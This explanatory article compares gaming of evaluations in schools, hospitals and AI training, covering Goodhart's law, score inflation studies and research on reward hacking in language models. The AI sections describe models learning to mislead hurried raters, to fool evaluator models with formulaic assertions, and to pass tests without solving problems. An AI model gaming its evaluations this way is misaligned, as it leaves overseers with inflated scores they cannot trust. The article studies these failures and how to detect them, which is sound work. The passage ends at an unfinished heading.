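# How schools, hospitals, audited firms and AI models exploit gaps in their evaluations

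## What it means to exploit an evaluation

An evaluation scores a piece of work so that someone who cannot watch all of it can still reward it, correct it or compare it with other work. Schools set exams, health ministries publish waiting times, auditors examine company accounts, and AI developers grade the outputs of language models. The score stands in for something harder to observe, such as an education or a correct answer to a difficult question. Once pay, survival or further training depends on the score, there are usually ways to raise it that do not improve the underlying work, and some that make it worse.

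Discussing schools and AI models together requires a few shared terms. An *optimized agent* is a person, organization or AI model that reward or selection has shaped to score well on some measure. The *evaluator* assigns the score, and can be an exam, an inspector, an auditor, a human rater, a set of automatic tests or another AI model. The score is a *proxy* for the *true objective*, which is what the designers of the evaluation want done. A *blind spot* is a difference in real quality that the evaluator does not detect. Raising the proxy by means that do not serve the true objective is called *gaming* when people or organizations do it and *reward hacking* when an AI system does it, in training or on a set task. Neither term implies intent. A school may start drilling its students because it copied the methods of highly rated schools, and a training algorithm strengthens whatever output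 scores well.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating social programs, stated what people now call Campbell's law in a paper for a September 1974 seminar on social research and public policy. The law makes two claims, and Campbell himself spoke of laws in the plural. The first is that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", which makes the number less trustworthy. The second is that heavier use makes the indicator more likely to change the activities it is meant to track for the worse.

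One of Campbell's examples of the changed work was an employment office. When the office rated staff by cases handled, they rushed through interviews and achieved little. When it rated them by job placements, they concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote counts were protected by elaborate precautions and the census by very few, yet Campbell thought people were right to trust the census more, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently no political decision had depended on the census. Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal.

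Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a similar idea through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had targeted, as Goodhart recalls in a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in July 1975 he therefore proposed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*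 as the paper with the first reference to the law. According to a reference work quoted in McIntyre (2000), these relationships collapsed because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets.

Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, who was following Keith Hoskin's 1996 work, as McIntyre notes. Her wording is more general than Goodhart's and also stronger, since a regularity that tends to collapse may still hold for a while, or in part, but a measure that ceases to be good is of no further use. The slogan also leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities want to show they met the targets they set, so they may go easy on the regulated when they see them manipulating the outcome.

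### What can lie behind a better score

Neither law is much help in designing a particular evaluation, because neither distinguishes the ways in which a score can rise. Suppose a school authority pays teachers according to their pupils' results on a test of basic skills. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) took this example from American debates of the time. A teacher may respond by teaching better, so that marks rise because pupils have learned more. The teacher may instead take time away from writing, discussion and curiosity and spend it on the skills in the test. Pupils then get better at those skills, and the marks reflect this accurately, but pupils lose out in areas the test doesn't cover. Or the teacher may falsify the record. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave geography pupils answers to questions on the statewide tests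 to improve her own performance rating.

These responses call for different remedies. Securing the exam papers better would have stopped the teacher in Greenville, but it would not stop a colleague from dropping essay writing. It is also sometimes unclear whether a shift of effort counts as gaming. Extra arithmetic serves the true objective to some degree, even if the pupils would have gained more from writing essays, while practice in guessing multiple-choice answers hardly serves it.

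The person reading the result has the harder position, since all of these responses can produce the same number. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, published in the medical journal BMJ, set out four situations that neither government nor the public can tell apart when an organization reports that it has met its targets:

1. All is well, and performance is as desired everywhere, including where nobody measured it.
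2. Performance is as desired where someone measured it, at the cost of unacceptably poor performance elsewhere.
3. The reported figures look fine, but the organization's actions were at odds with the purpose of the target. Bevan and Hood call this "hitting the target and missing the point".
4. The organization missed the target and concealed the fact, through ambiguous reporting or outright fabrication.

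Campbell's Soviet factories illustrate "missing the point". When planners judged output by weight, a nail factory made its largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of items, it made its smallest. The problem was in the measured activity itself, because weight had once been a fair summary of useful output but no longer was. This differs from a teacher dropping essays or leaking answers, since the factory had neglected no other duty and its reports were true.

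Bevan and Hood argue that management by targets rests on three assumptions, which this list puts in doubt: that someone can set targets for the things that matter, that the measured part can stand for the whole, and that what the measures omit is unimportant. They borrow a distinction between two kinds of measure, dials and tin openers. A dial, such as a waiting time, can be read directly, while a tin opener, such as a hospital's death rate, is only a reason to investigate further. There were no usable data of either kind for much of the clinical quality of health care. Finding out which of the four situations holds therefore requires evidence beyond the target figure. Ideally, this includes an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same true objective for which the agent received no reward.

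### The Holmstrom-Milgrom model

Shifts of effort are the easiest response to overlook, because every figure involved may be correct. Holmstrom and Milgrom developed what is now the standard mathematical model of them. In their model, a principal, such as an employer or a school authority, wants several things from an agent, who decides how much effort to put into each. The principal cannot see the effort, only imperfect signals of some of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those signals. In older models with a single task, the main drawback of a bonus was that it exposed the agent to risk. With several tasks, the bonus also affects how the agent divides effort among them.

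Two assumptions are important. The first is that people do some work without a bonus, because they like working up to a point. The second is that effort on one task may make effort on another harder, since both take the same time and energy.

A small example with invented numbers makes the mechanism visible. Let a be effort on the measured task, b effort on the unmeasured one, and w the bonus per unit of a. The agent chooses a and b, neither below zero, so as to maximize

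wa + (a + b) − (a² + b²)/2 − ab/2

The first term is the bonus, and the second, (a + b), is the satisfaction the agent gets from either kind of work without extra pay. The squared terms make each kind of effort more tiring as the agent does more of it, and the last term makes each more tiring as the agent does more of the other. The agent increases each kind of effort until one more unit would be as tiring as it is rewarding, which gives two conditions, a + b/2 = 1 + w and b + a/2 = 1. For bonuses from 0 to 1, the solution is a = 2/3 + 4w/3 and b = 2/3 − 2w/3.

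Suppose now that unmeasured work is worth three times as much to the principal as measured work, so total value is a + 3b.

| Bonus (w) | Measured effort (a) | Unmeasured effort (b) | Total effort | Total value (a + 3b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a bonus of 1, the measured score triples and the agent works 50% more than before, but the principal gets 25% less value. Nobody has lied, and an inspector would find the record of *a* accurate.

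Bonuses do not always do this. In the example, each unit of bonus raises measured effort by 4/3 and lowers unmeasured effort by 2/3, so the bonus reduces total value only if the unmeasured work is worth more than twice the measured work. If the two were worth the same, a bonus of 1 would raise total value from 1.33 to 2. Without the last term, the tasks no longer compete, and b stays at 1 whatever the bonus. If the term's sign is reversed, so that work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus of 1 raises a from 2 to 3.33 and b from 2 to 2.67. This may be the case for a teacher whose grammar lessons make essays easier to teach. Finding out whether a given pair of tasks competes requires evidence from outside the model.

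Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives the same threshold, beyond which the ideal bonus is negative. A penalty for scoring well is unworkable because an agent can usually lower a score freely, so the principal does best to offer no bonus. They also consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. Suppose the job is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, and time spent on it competes directly with time spent on finishing punctually. They prove that the best contract of this type then pays a fixed sum and no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk. They also suggest dividing the work, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else.

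In the example, *a* always represents honest work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the agent might also manipulate the measure, and that the principal would then have to weigh the resources wasted on manipulation against the real effort the bonus encourages.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI training. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation signal, rather than the designers' goal, drives the agent's behavior. The agent weights each covered aspect by a mix of its reward and its true importance, but weights each uncovered aspect by only (1 − λ) times its true importance. From this, Wang and Huang prove that, whatever the training method, uncovered aspects never receive more effort than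 the designers would want and in general receive less.

The proof is valid under its assumptions, but its conclusion depends heavily on the fixed budget. Putting more of that budget into one aspect of quality leaves less for the others, so the theorem excludes the case in which training on a checked skill also improves an unchecked one. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which depends on λ. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation.

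### Where a language model's rewards come from

A language model that has only learned to predict text is fluent but not especially helpful or truthful. For the next stage of training many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. It proceeds in steps:

1. People judge a collection of the model's outputs, often by looking at two responses to the same request and choosing the better one.
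2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. It gives each response a number, and the difference between two numbers translates into a probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. With the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−d) for a difference d, equal numbers mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behavior. A small penalty permits a harder search for high scores.

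In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people are involved mainly at the start. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused rewards. The first is the true objective, such as whether an answer is correct. Determining this typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The second is the human rating, which developers usually collect from people in a hurry, who miss subtle errors and tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long answers. The third is the training signal, an automatic imitation of the human rating. Only the training signal acts on the language model directly, so the algorithm optimizes a proxy for human ratings, which are themselves a proxy for the true objective.

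A model can exploit a flaw in its training signal that people don't share, or one that they do. As an example of the first, Wen and colleagues cite a summarizing system that was rewarded by an automatic score called ROUGE and learned to write barely readable summaries, which any reader can reject. But a reward model trained on human ratings also learns the raters' weaknesses, and a language model that exploits those will produce errors that people approve of. This second case is more dangerous, and Wen and colleagues went on to test it with human raters.

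Developers can also take people out of the first step by having an AI model judge the responses. This is cheaper than using human raters, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots and linguistic biases. Alternatively, the reward can come from an automatic check, in which a program runs the model's code against a set of tests or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Models can still exploit these checks because they cover little, though people often assume they are safe from reward hacking since flattery has no effect on them. If only the final answer counts, a lucky guess with invented reasoning receives the same reward as a valid derivation. Similarly, code that handles only the tested inputs receives the same reward as code that handles all inputs.

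Some researchers define reward hacking more narrowly than the definition given earlier. Wang and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, use the term only when optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. A coding model might recognize the test inputs for a problem it could not have solved anyway and return the expected outputs. Its true performance on that problem stays at zero, so the narrow definition would exclude this case, although anyone relying on the test results would want to know about it.

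### Harder to do and harder to assess

People might naturally expect more exploitation on harder tasks, but a task can be harder in two ways. It is *harder to do* when honest success takes the agent more work, skill or luck, and *harder to assess* when the evaluator needs more time, knowledge or access to tell good work from bad.

A task can be harder to do than to check, or the reverse. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes most people some time with pencil and paper, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. With much larger numbers, the search can become immensely long while the check remains easy. The reading task that Wen and colleagues used is an example of the reverse. A model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argues for its answer. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had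 established the correct answers, but the raters in the experiment had three minutes for each question. A shorter time limit doesn't change the model's task, but it makes a wrong answer with a good argument much harder to catch.

The two kinds of difficulty should encourage exploitation in different ways. When a task becomes harder to do honestly, a shortcut that takes the same effort as before becomes more attractive, even if the evaluator is just as likely to catch it. When assessment becomes harder, more shortcuts go unnoticed, even on tasks the agent could easily have done properly. Real tasks often change in both respects at once. Wang and Huang observe that an AI system with several tools can go wrong in using each tool and in combining them, and ten tools make 45 pairs. A long software project that uses all ten is more work than a short exercise, both for the model and for whoever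 checks it. If reward hacking turns out to be more common on the long project, that alone does not show which difficulty is responsible.

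## Checking whether a rise in scores is real

Evaluators usually check whether a rise in scores is real by looking for a similar rise on an audit measure, which doesn't affect the agent's rewards. If pupils have become better readers, they should do better on any sound reading test, including one that nobody prepared them for. If they improve a lot on the test that decides their school's rewards but hardly at all on the audit test, much of the gain is probably specific to the first test. Education researchers call this excess gain *score inflation* and have looked for it this way since about 1990.

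The method works because a test is a small sample of a subject. People treat a mathematics score as a measure of how well a student knows mathematics, but the test contains only a few dozen questions, so the score is useful only if performance on those questions carries over to the rest of the subject. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015), Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, points out that a gain in scores has to carry over in the same way. He also quotes a warning that E. F. Lindquist, an early designer of standardized tests, gave in 1951, more than two decades before Campbell and Goodhart. Lindquist expected the continued use of a test to weaken its correlation with the achievement it stood for, because rewards for high scores would make the tested behavior the real goal of teaching.

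Koretz distinguishes two ways teachers can inflate scores without cheating. In *reallocation*, they shift effort toward the parts of a subject that the test emphasizes, so the total score overstates the pupil's grasp of the whole subject. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled this kind of shift. In *coaching*, teachers exploit incidental features of the test, such as question format. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorizing the most common whole-number solutions to the Pythagorean theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who did this could answer the usual questions without understanding the theorem.

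An audit test with the same emphasis as the rewarded test would miss reallocation, and one with the same style of question would miss coaching. The audit test therefore has to differ from the rewarded test in every feature the agent could have exploited. But each difference is also another possible explanation for a gap between the results of the two tests.

### How to make the comparison

1. Choose the audit measure. It should support the same conclusion as the rewarded measure, and the agent should have no reason to prepare for it. Most American studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal program that tests a sample of pupils in each state. No pupil or school receives a NAEP score, and trained outsiders, not the class teacher, supervise the test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the program can cover more of the subject than a single paper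 could.

2. Put both gains on one scale. Pass rates are unsuitable because they depend on where each test sets its pass mark, and they miss changes among pupils far above or below it. Researchers instead divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading by about 0.25 standard deviations.

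3. Subtract one gain from the other and estimate the error of the difference. If the errors in the two gains are independent, the error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a noisy audit makes for a noisy gap however precise the rewarded measure is.

4. Rule out innocent causes. The two tests may cover different content, different pupils may have taken them, or pupils may have changed how hard they try on one of them. A test may also be so easy that the best pupils have no room to improve.

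Content is the hardest of these to rule out. Suppose a state test gives more weight to fractions than the audit does, and teachers spend more time on fractions. The extra gain is real progress toward the state's goals if the state considers fractions more important, but it is inflation if the test's designers chose fractions as a convenient sample of arithmetic. The data could be identical in both cases, so someone has to decide beforehand what conclusion the score is supposed to support.

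The group of pupils who take the audit test can also change. Some people doubted Kentucky's gain in NAEP reading between 1994 and 1998 because schools had excluded some pupils with disabilities from the later test. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher used the state's own high-stakes reading test to check the gain. The researcher compared the excluded fourth graders with similar pupils who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

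### State tests in Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or sanctioned schools according to how each year's pupils scored compared with earlier pupils on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), a test that followed the state's own teaching standards. In a 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the large gains reflected learning. They found that KIRIS scores had diverged from scores on lower-stakes tests of the same subjects. In Education Week in 2008, Koretz described the Kentucky results as some of the most serious score inflation in the research literature.

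Koretz argues that teaching to a test can inflate scores even when the test matches the curriculum, because any test leaves things out and teachers may neglect material that matters to the conclusion people draw. Kentucky's teachers gave a similar account in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a 1996 survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues. They credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Their admission carries some weight because they had good reason to claim that their pupils had learned more.

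Texas pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders in 1994 with fourth graders in 1998. White pupils' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49, but pupils of color gained only 0.15 on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved more than the country as a whole on NAEP, by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, but the TAAS gains over a similar period were much larger.

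The gap between white and Black pupils also grew slightly on NAEP but narrowed sharply on TAAS, to about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suspected that TAAS was too easy for some pupils, which could make the gap look smaller than it was. But that would also have limited how much scores could rise, so it cannot explain why the overall gains on TAAS were so large.

In a second part of the study, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS in spring 1997 and, a few weeks later, three different audit tests with no stakes, two in science and one in mathematics. When Klein and colleagues compared school averages, the three audit tests agreed closely with one another, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 none), but their correlations with TAAS ranged from −0.07 to 0.21. Among individual pupils, TAAS and the audit tests correlated reasonably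 well, at 0.42 to 0.53. This pattern could arise if some schools had prepared for TAAS more than others, because preparation would raise a whole school's TAAS average without much changing the order of pupils within it. The schools were all in one part of Texas and did not represent the state, so Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

None of this shows what the extra TAAS gains consisted of. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems and examined the Texas tests question by question. NAEP had some open-ended questions and allowed calculators and rulers on others, but these differences did not explain the divergence between the two tests' gains. Differences in skills and format accounted for the extra gain among fourth graders but not among eighth graders,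 where the cause is still unknown. The fourth-grade result fits reallocation and coaching, but it would also fit a state that simply taught different things.

### How much one state's gap can prove

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 in the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2009 to 2024. The main analysis leaves out 2019 to 2022, because of the pandemic and because the interval was three years instead of two. It also leaves out cases where a state changed its test or pass marks, or lacked adequate data. The remaining data are 628 pairs of two-year changes, each pairing a change on the state test with one on NAEP.

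| Period | Pairs | State tests | NAEP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 133 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| 2011–13 | 142 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.001 |
| 2013–15 | 26 | 0.084 | −0.001 | 0.085 |
| 2015–17 | 105 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 |
| 2017–19 | 93 | 0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 |
| 2022–24 | 129 | 0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 |

The figures are average changes in standard deviations, and rounding explains differences of 0.001. State test scores rose by about 0.05 more than NAEP scores every two years (0.045 for the whole period and 0.049 since 2015). Two earlier studies found a gap of about 0.08. Jacob's covered four states in the 1990s, and Andrew Ho's covered 26 states from 2003 to 2005. The gap is now smaller than in those studies, but it has appeared in every period except 2011–13.

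The average gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual gaps vary by about 0.09 around it, so even if each state counted as only one observation, the standard error of the average would be about 0.013. The cause is less certain. Reardon and colleagues note that the gap is consistent with score inflation, but also with state tests reflecting good teaching of the state's curriculum in ways that NAEP does not.

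The main difficulty in checking a single state's gains is that NAEP, the audit test, measures changes imprecisely. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in a state, while nearly every pupil takes the state test. The *reliability* of a measured change is the share of its variation across states that reflects true differences rather than error. For two-year NAEP changes it is only 0.49, and since 2015 it has been 0.38.

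Suppose a state's own test score rises by 0.10 over two years and its NAEP score rises by 0.05. The gap of 0.05 equals the national average. With the errors that reardon and colleagues report for the years since 2015, the NAEP change has a standard error of 0.046 and the state change has one of roughly 0.009. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.046² + 0.009²), or about 0.047. The 95 percent range for the gap is therefore −0.04 to 0.14, so the state may have no inflation or a gap nearly three times the average.

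Even this range is probably too narrow. State tests contain new questions each year, and statisticians link the new scale to the old one using questions that appear on both tests. The choice of shared questions adds error that remains even when every pupil is tested. With plausible values from earlier research, the 95 percent range widens from 0.09 either side of the estimate to between 0.13 and 0.15.

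A measured gap of 0.20 would rule out chance, even with the wider range, but differences in test content could still explain it. A measured gap of zero would not prove that the state's rise was real, since the true gap could easily be 0.05. Comparing scores over more years helps if the gap keeps growing, but the connecting errors grow too, and states often replace their tests before enough years have passed. Only about 17 percent of state tests kept a comparable scale from 2013 to 2015, when many states were adopting new tests.

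Subtracting 0.05 from every state's gain does not work either, because true gaps differ from state to state. The model by Reardon and colleagues instead predicts a NAEP change from the state change and pulls the prediction toward the national average. For the state in the example, a gain of 0.10 on the state test predicts a true NAEP gain of only about 0.005. Adding the observed NAEP gain of 0.05 raises the estimate to about 0.015, with a typical error of 0.022. Most of that observed gain was probably sampling luck, because true NAEP changes since 2015 have averaged slightly below zero and varied little. A biased measure can therefore help correct a noisy audit if someone has estimated how the two usually move together.

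### Pressure or lax security

Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, agrees that score inflation is real and common but disputes its cause. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, in the Nonpartisan Education Review, sets out his case. The title refers to a 1980s finding by John Cannell, a physician, that every state giving nationally normed tests claimed to be above average. Phelps argues that Cannell mainly blamed cheating and lax security, and that Koretz and his colleagues were wrong to use the finding as evidence against high stakes. He adds, in the same journal, that the tests in their first study of inflation had no stakes.

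Koretz largely concedes that teachers in the district he studied did not face the tangible sanctions that became common later, though they felt strong pressure to raise scores. He concludes that inflation depends on perceived pressure. This may be right, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, since a researcher who finds inflated scores can usually find some pressure on teachers too. The study does show that removing formal rewards won't necessarily prevent inflation.

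Phelps also has a point about supervision. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, while people with no stake in the results usually gave NAEP. Because the tests differ in both stakes and supervision, a gap between their results cannot show which is responsible. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare tests that differ in supervision but not in stakes, or the reverse.

Lax security is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. Texas published its questions after each round and used very similar ones the next year, so schools could drill pupils on old papers without breaking any rule. Kentucky's teachers themselves cited preparation and familiarity with the test as reasons for the gains. Jacob found that differences in skills and format accounted for the extra gain among Texas fourth graders, and there would be little reason to expect this if teachers had mostly altered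 or supplied answers. Cheating could still explain the eighth graders' extra gain. The evidence that preparing for a particular test inflates scores is better than the evidence that formal stakes do.

Phelps also complains, again in the Nonpartisan Education Review, that these studies do not control for test content or administration. If he is right, a low-stakes test may be a poor audit, for instance because pupils do not try. But a steady lack of effort would lower the first and last NAEP scores equally and leave the gain unchanged. Effort on NAEP would have to fall relative to effort on state tests, by the equivalent of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, to produce the average gap. The extra tests in the 20 Texas schools also had no stakes, yet their results correlated with one another and with school poverty in the usual way, which would not have happened if pupils had answered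 randomly or carelessly. The reliability of 0.49 is a serious weakness of low-stakes audits, but for NAEP it comes from small samples.

### Overoptimization curves in AI training

AI researchers can sometimes avoid the problem of differing content by creating the true objective themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model's responses against a proxy and used the gold model as the audit measure. Because the proxy was trained only to reproduce the gold model, any gap between the two scores had to come from its failure to do so.

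The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, without any further training. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued, and the proxy score overstated the improvement.

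To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model, which indicates how much more likely the optimized model's responses have become. If a response had a 5 percent chance at the start and has a 20 percent chance now, it is four times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The KL divergence is the average of such logarithms over the responses the optimized model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives about 5.9. The formulas use its square root, d:

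- best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

α is the early gain per unit of d, and β is how quickly that gain erodes. Both depend on the proxy, and researchers have to estimate them separately for each method. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula becomes d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, so the true reward peaks there. The last column is based on the assumption that the proxy score keeps rising by 1 for each unit of d.

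| d | KL divergence (d²) | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.875 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

At d = 10 the proxy reward is at its highest so far, while the true reward is back where it started. These values make the arithmetic easy, but reaching even d = 5 by sampling would take about 200 billion responses. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses and then found that it still held for up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Its formula cannot hold near d = 0, where the slope would be infinite.

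Two kinds of error can produce such curves. If the proxy equals the true reward plus ordinary random noise, some high scores are partly due to luck, so the proxy overstates a real gain. Such noise would not make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned to reward longer answers and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

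Larger proxies and more comparison data both reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is common in RLHF, had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might break down once models could actively manipulate a proxy. Later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fitted about as well.

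Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of comparison data, which the earlier study had left unclear. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best true gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can add little and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the predicted effect of data using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, far larger than the proxies. The prediction fitted well even when noise reversed a third of the labels, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent, so collecting more ratings is a slow way to make heavy optimization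 safe.

The AI experiments resemble the school studies in that the rewarded score rises faster than the audit measure. But the school studies give no evidence of a peak after which more pressure lowers true achievement, since in Texas both TAAS and NAEP scores rose. The AI experiments use a gold model rather than a person as the audit measure, so a flaw that the gold model shares with the proxy would not appear as a gap between their scores.

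### When an AI model supplies the reward

Checking against known answers is a better audit where such answers exist. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics problems without using the answers as a reward. Instead, an evaluator model was asked of each solution, "Is the answer correct?", and the reward rose with the probability it assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the same model as the one being trained. Accuracy, measured against the known answers, rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly matching a model rewarded for correct answers.

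When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, and the evaluator accepted some that repeated the final answer many times or asserted that it was "the only logical conclusion". A developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. Stopping when measured accuracy peaked would have avoided the collapse, but the evaluator would have remained just as easy to fool.

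Averaging the judgments of four different evaluators did not prevent the collapse either. The reward became smoother, but the model found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. If evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that a gain is real.

Rentschler and Roberts got much better results by showing the evaluator a small number of correct answers. With answers to 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run, and with 1 percent it declined only slightly. They suggest that a trick that works on unchecked problems no longer raises the reward consistently if it fails on the checked ones. They tested small models on problems with short numerical answers, so the result may not extend to work whose quality is harder to establish. The known answers also become part of the reward, so a developer who wants to audit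 the trained model needs other known answers that were not used in training.

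## Tests that cover little and can be predicted

Preparing for a particular test works best when the test covers a small part of the subject, and the same part every year. Narrow coverage is nearly unavoidable because a test can only sample its subject. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) gives the example of eighth-grade mathematics, which may include arithmetic, measurement, plane geometry and basic algebra. A poll of 1,000 voters also relies on sampling, and it would be useless if one party knew who the 1,000 were and campaigned only to them.

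Test makers could avoid repetition more easily, but they often don't. Education Week printed two questions from consecutive years of the same test. In 2007 pupils had to write "three thousand nine hundred eight" in digits and could choose 398, 3,098, 3,908 or 3,980. In 2008 the number was "one thousand eight hundred four", with the choices 184, 1,084, 1,804 and 1,840. Both numbers have a zero in the tens place, the wrong answers contain the same mistakes in the same order, and the third choice is correct. Pupils still had to know the answer in 2008, but a teacher with the 2007 paper could tell exactly what to have them practice.

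New York law required the state to release all its test questions, which gave every teacher past papers. According to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, this made practice easier and made it harder for officials to keep the tests consistent. Test makers repeat some questions to link one year's scores to the next, but those questions are no longer safe to reuse once the state has published them. Test makers who want comparable scores therefore have a good reason to make each paper resemble the last, which makes the papers predictable.

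Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era*, looked for this pattern in question-by-question data from three states' mathematics and English tests. NCLB, the No Child Left Behind Act, was the federal law that required annual testing and penalized schools whose pupils fell short. Year after year, the tests emphasized some of each state's teaching standards and left out others, so a few standards supplied a large share of the points. Pupils also did better on questions about standards that had carried more points in earlier years. This could be because teachers concentrated on what they expected to come up, or because the frequently tested standards are ones that any teacher would spend time on. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, examined how the New York and Massachusetts tests created opportunities for score inflation. To learn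 whether teachers take such opportunities, researchers also have to observe the teachers.

### What Kenyan teachers did for prizes

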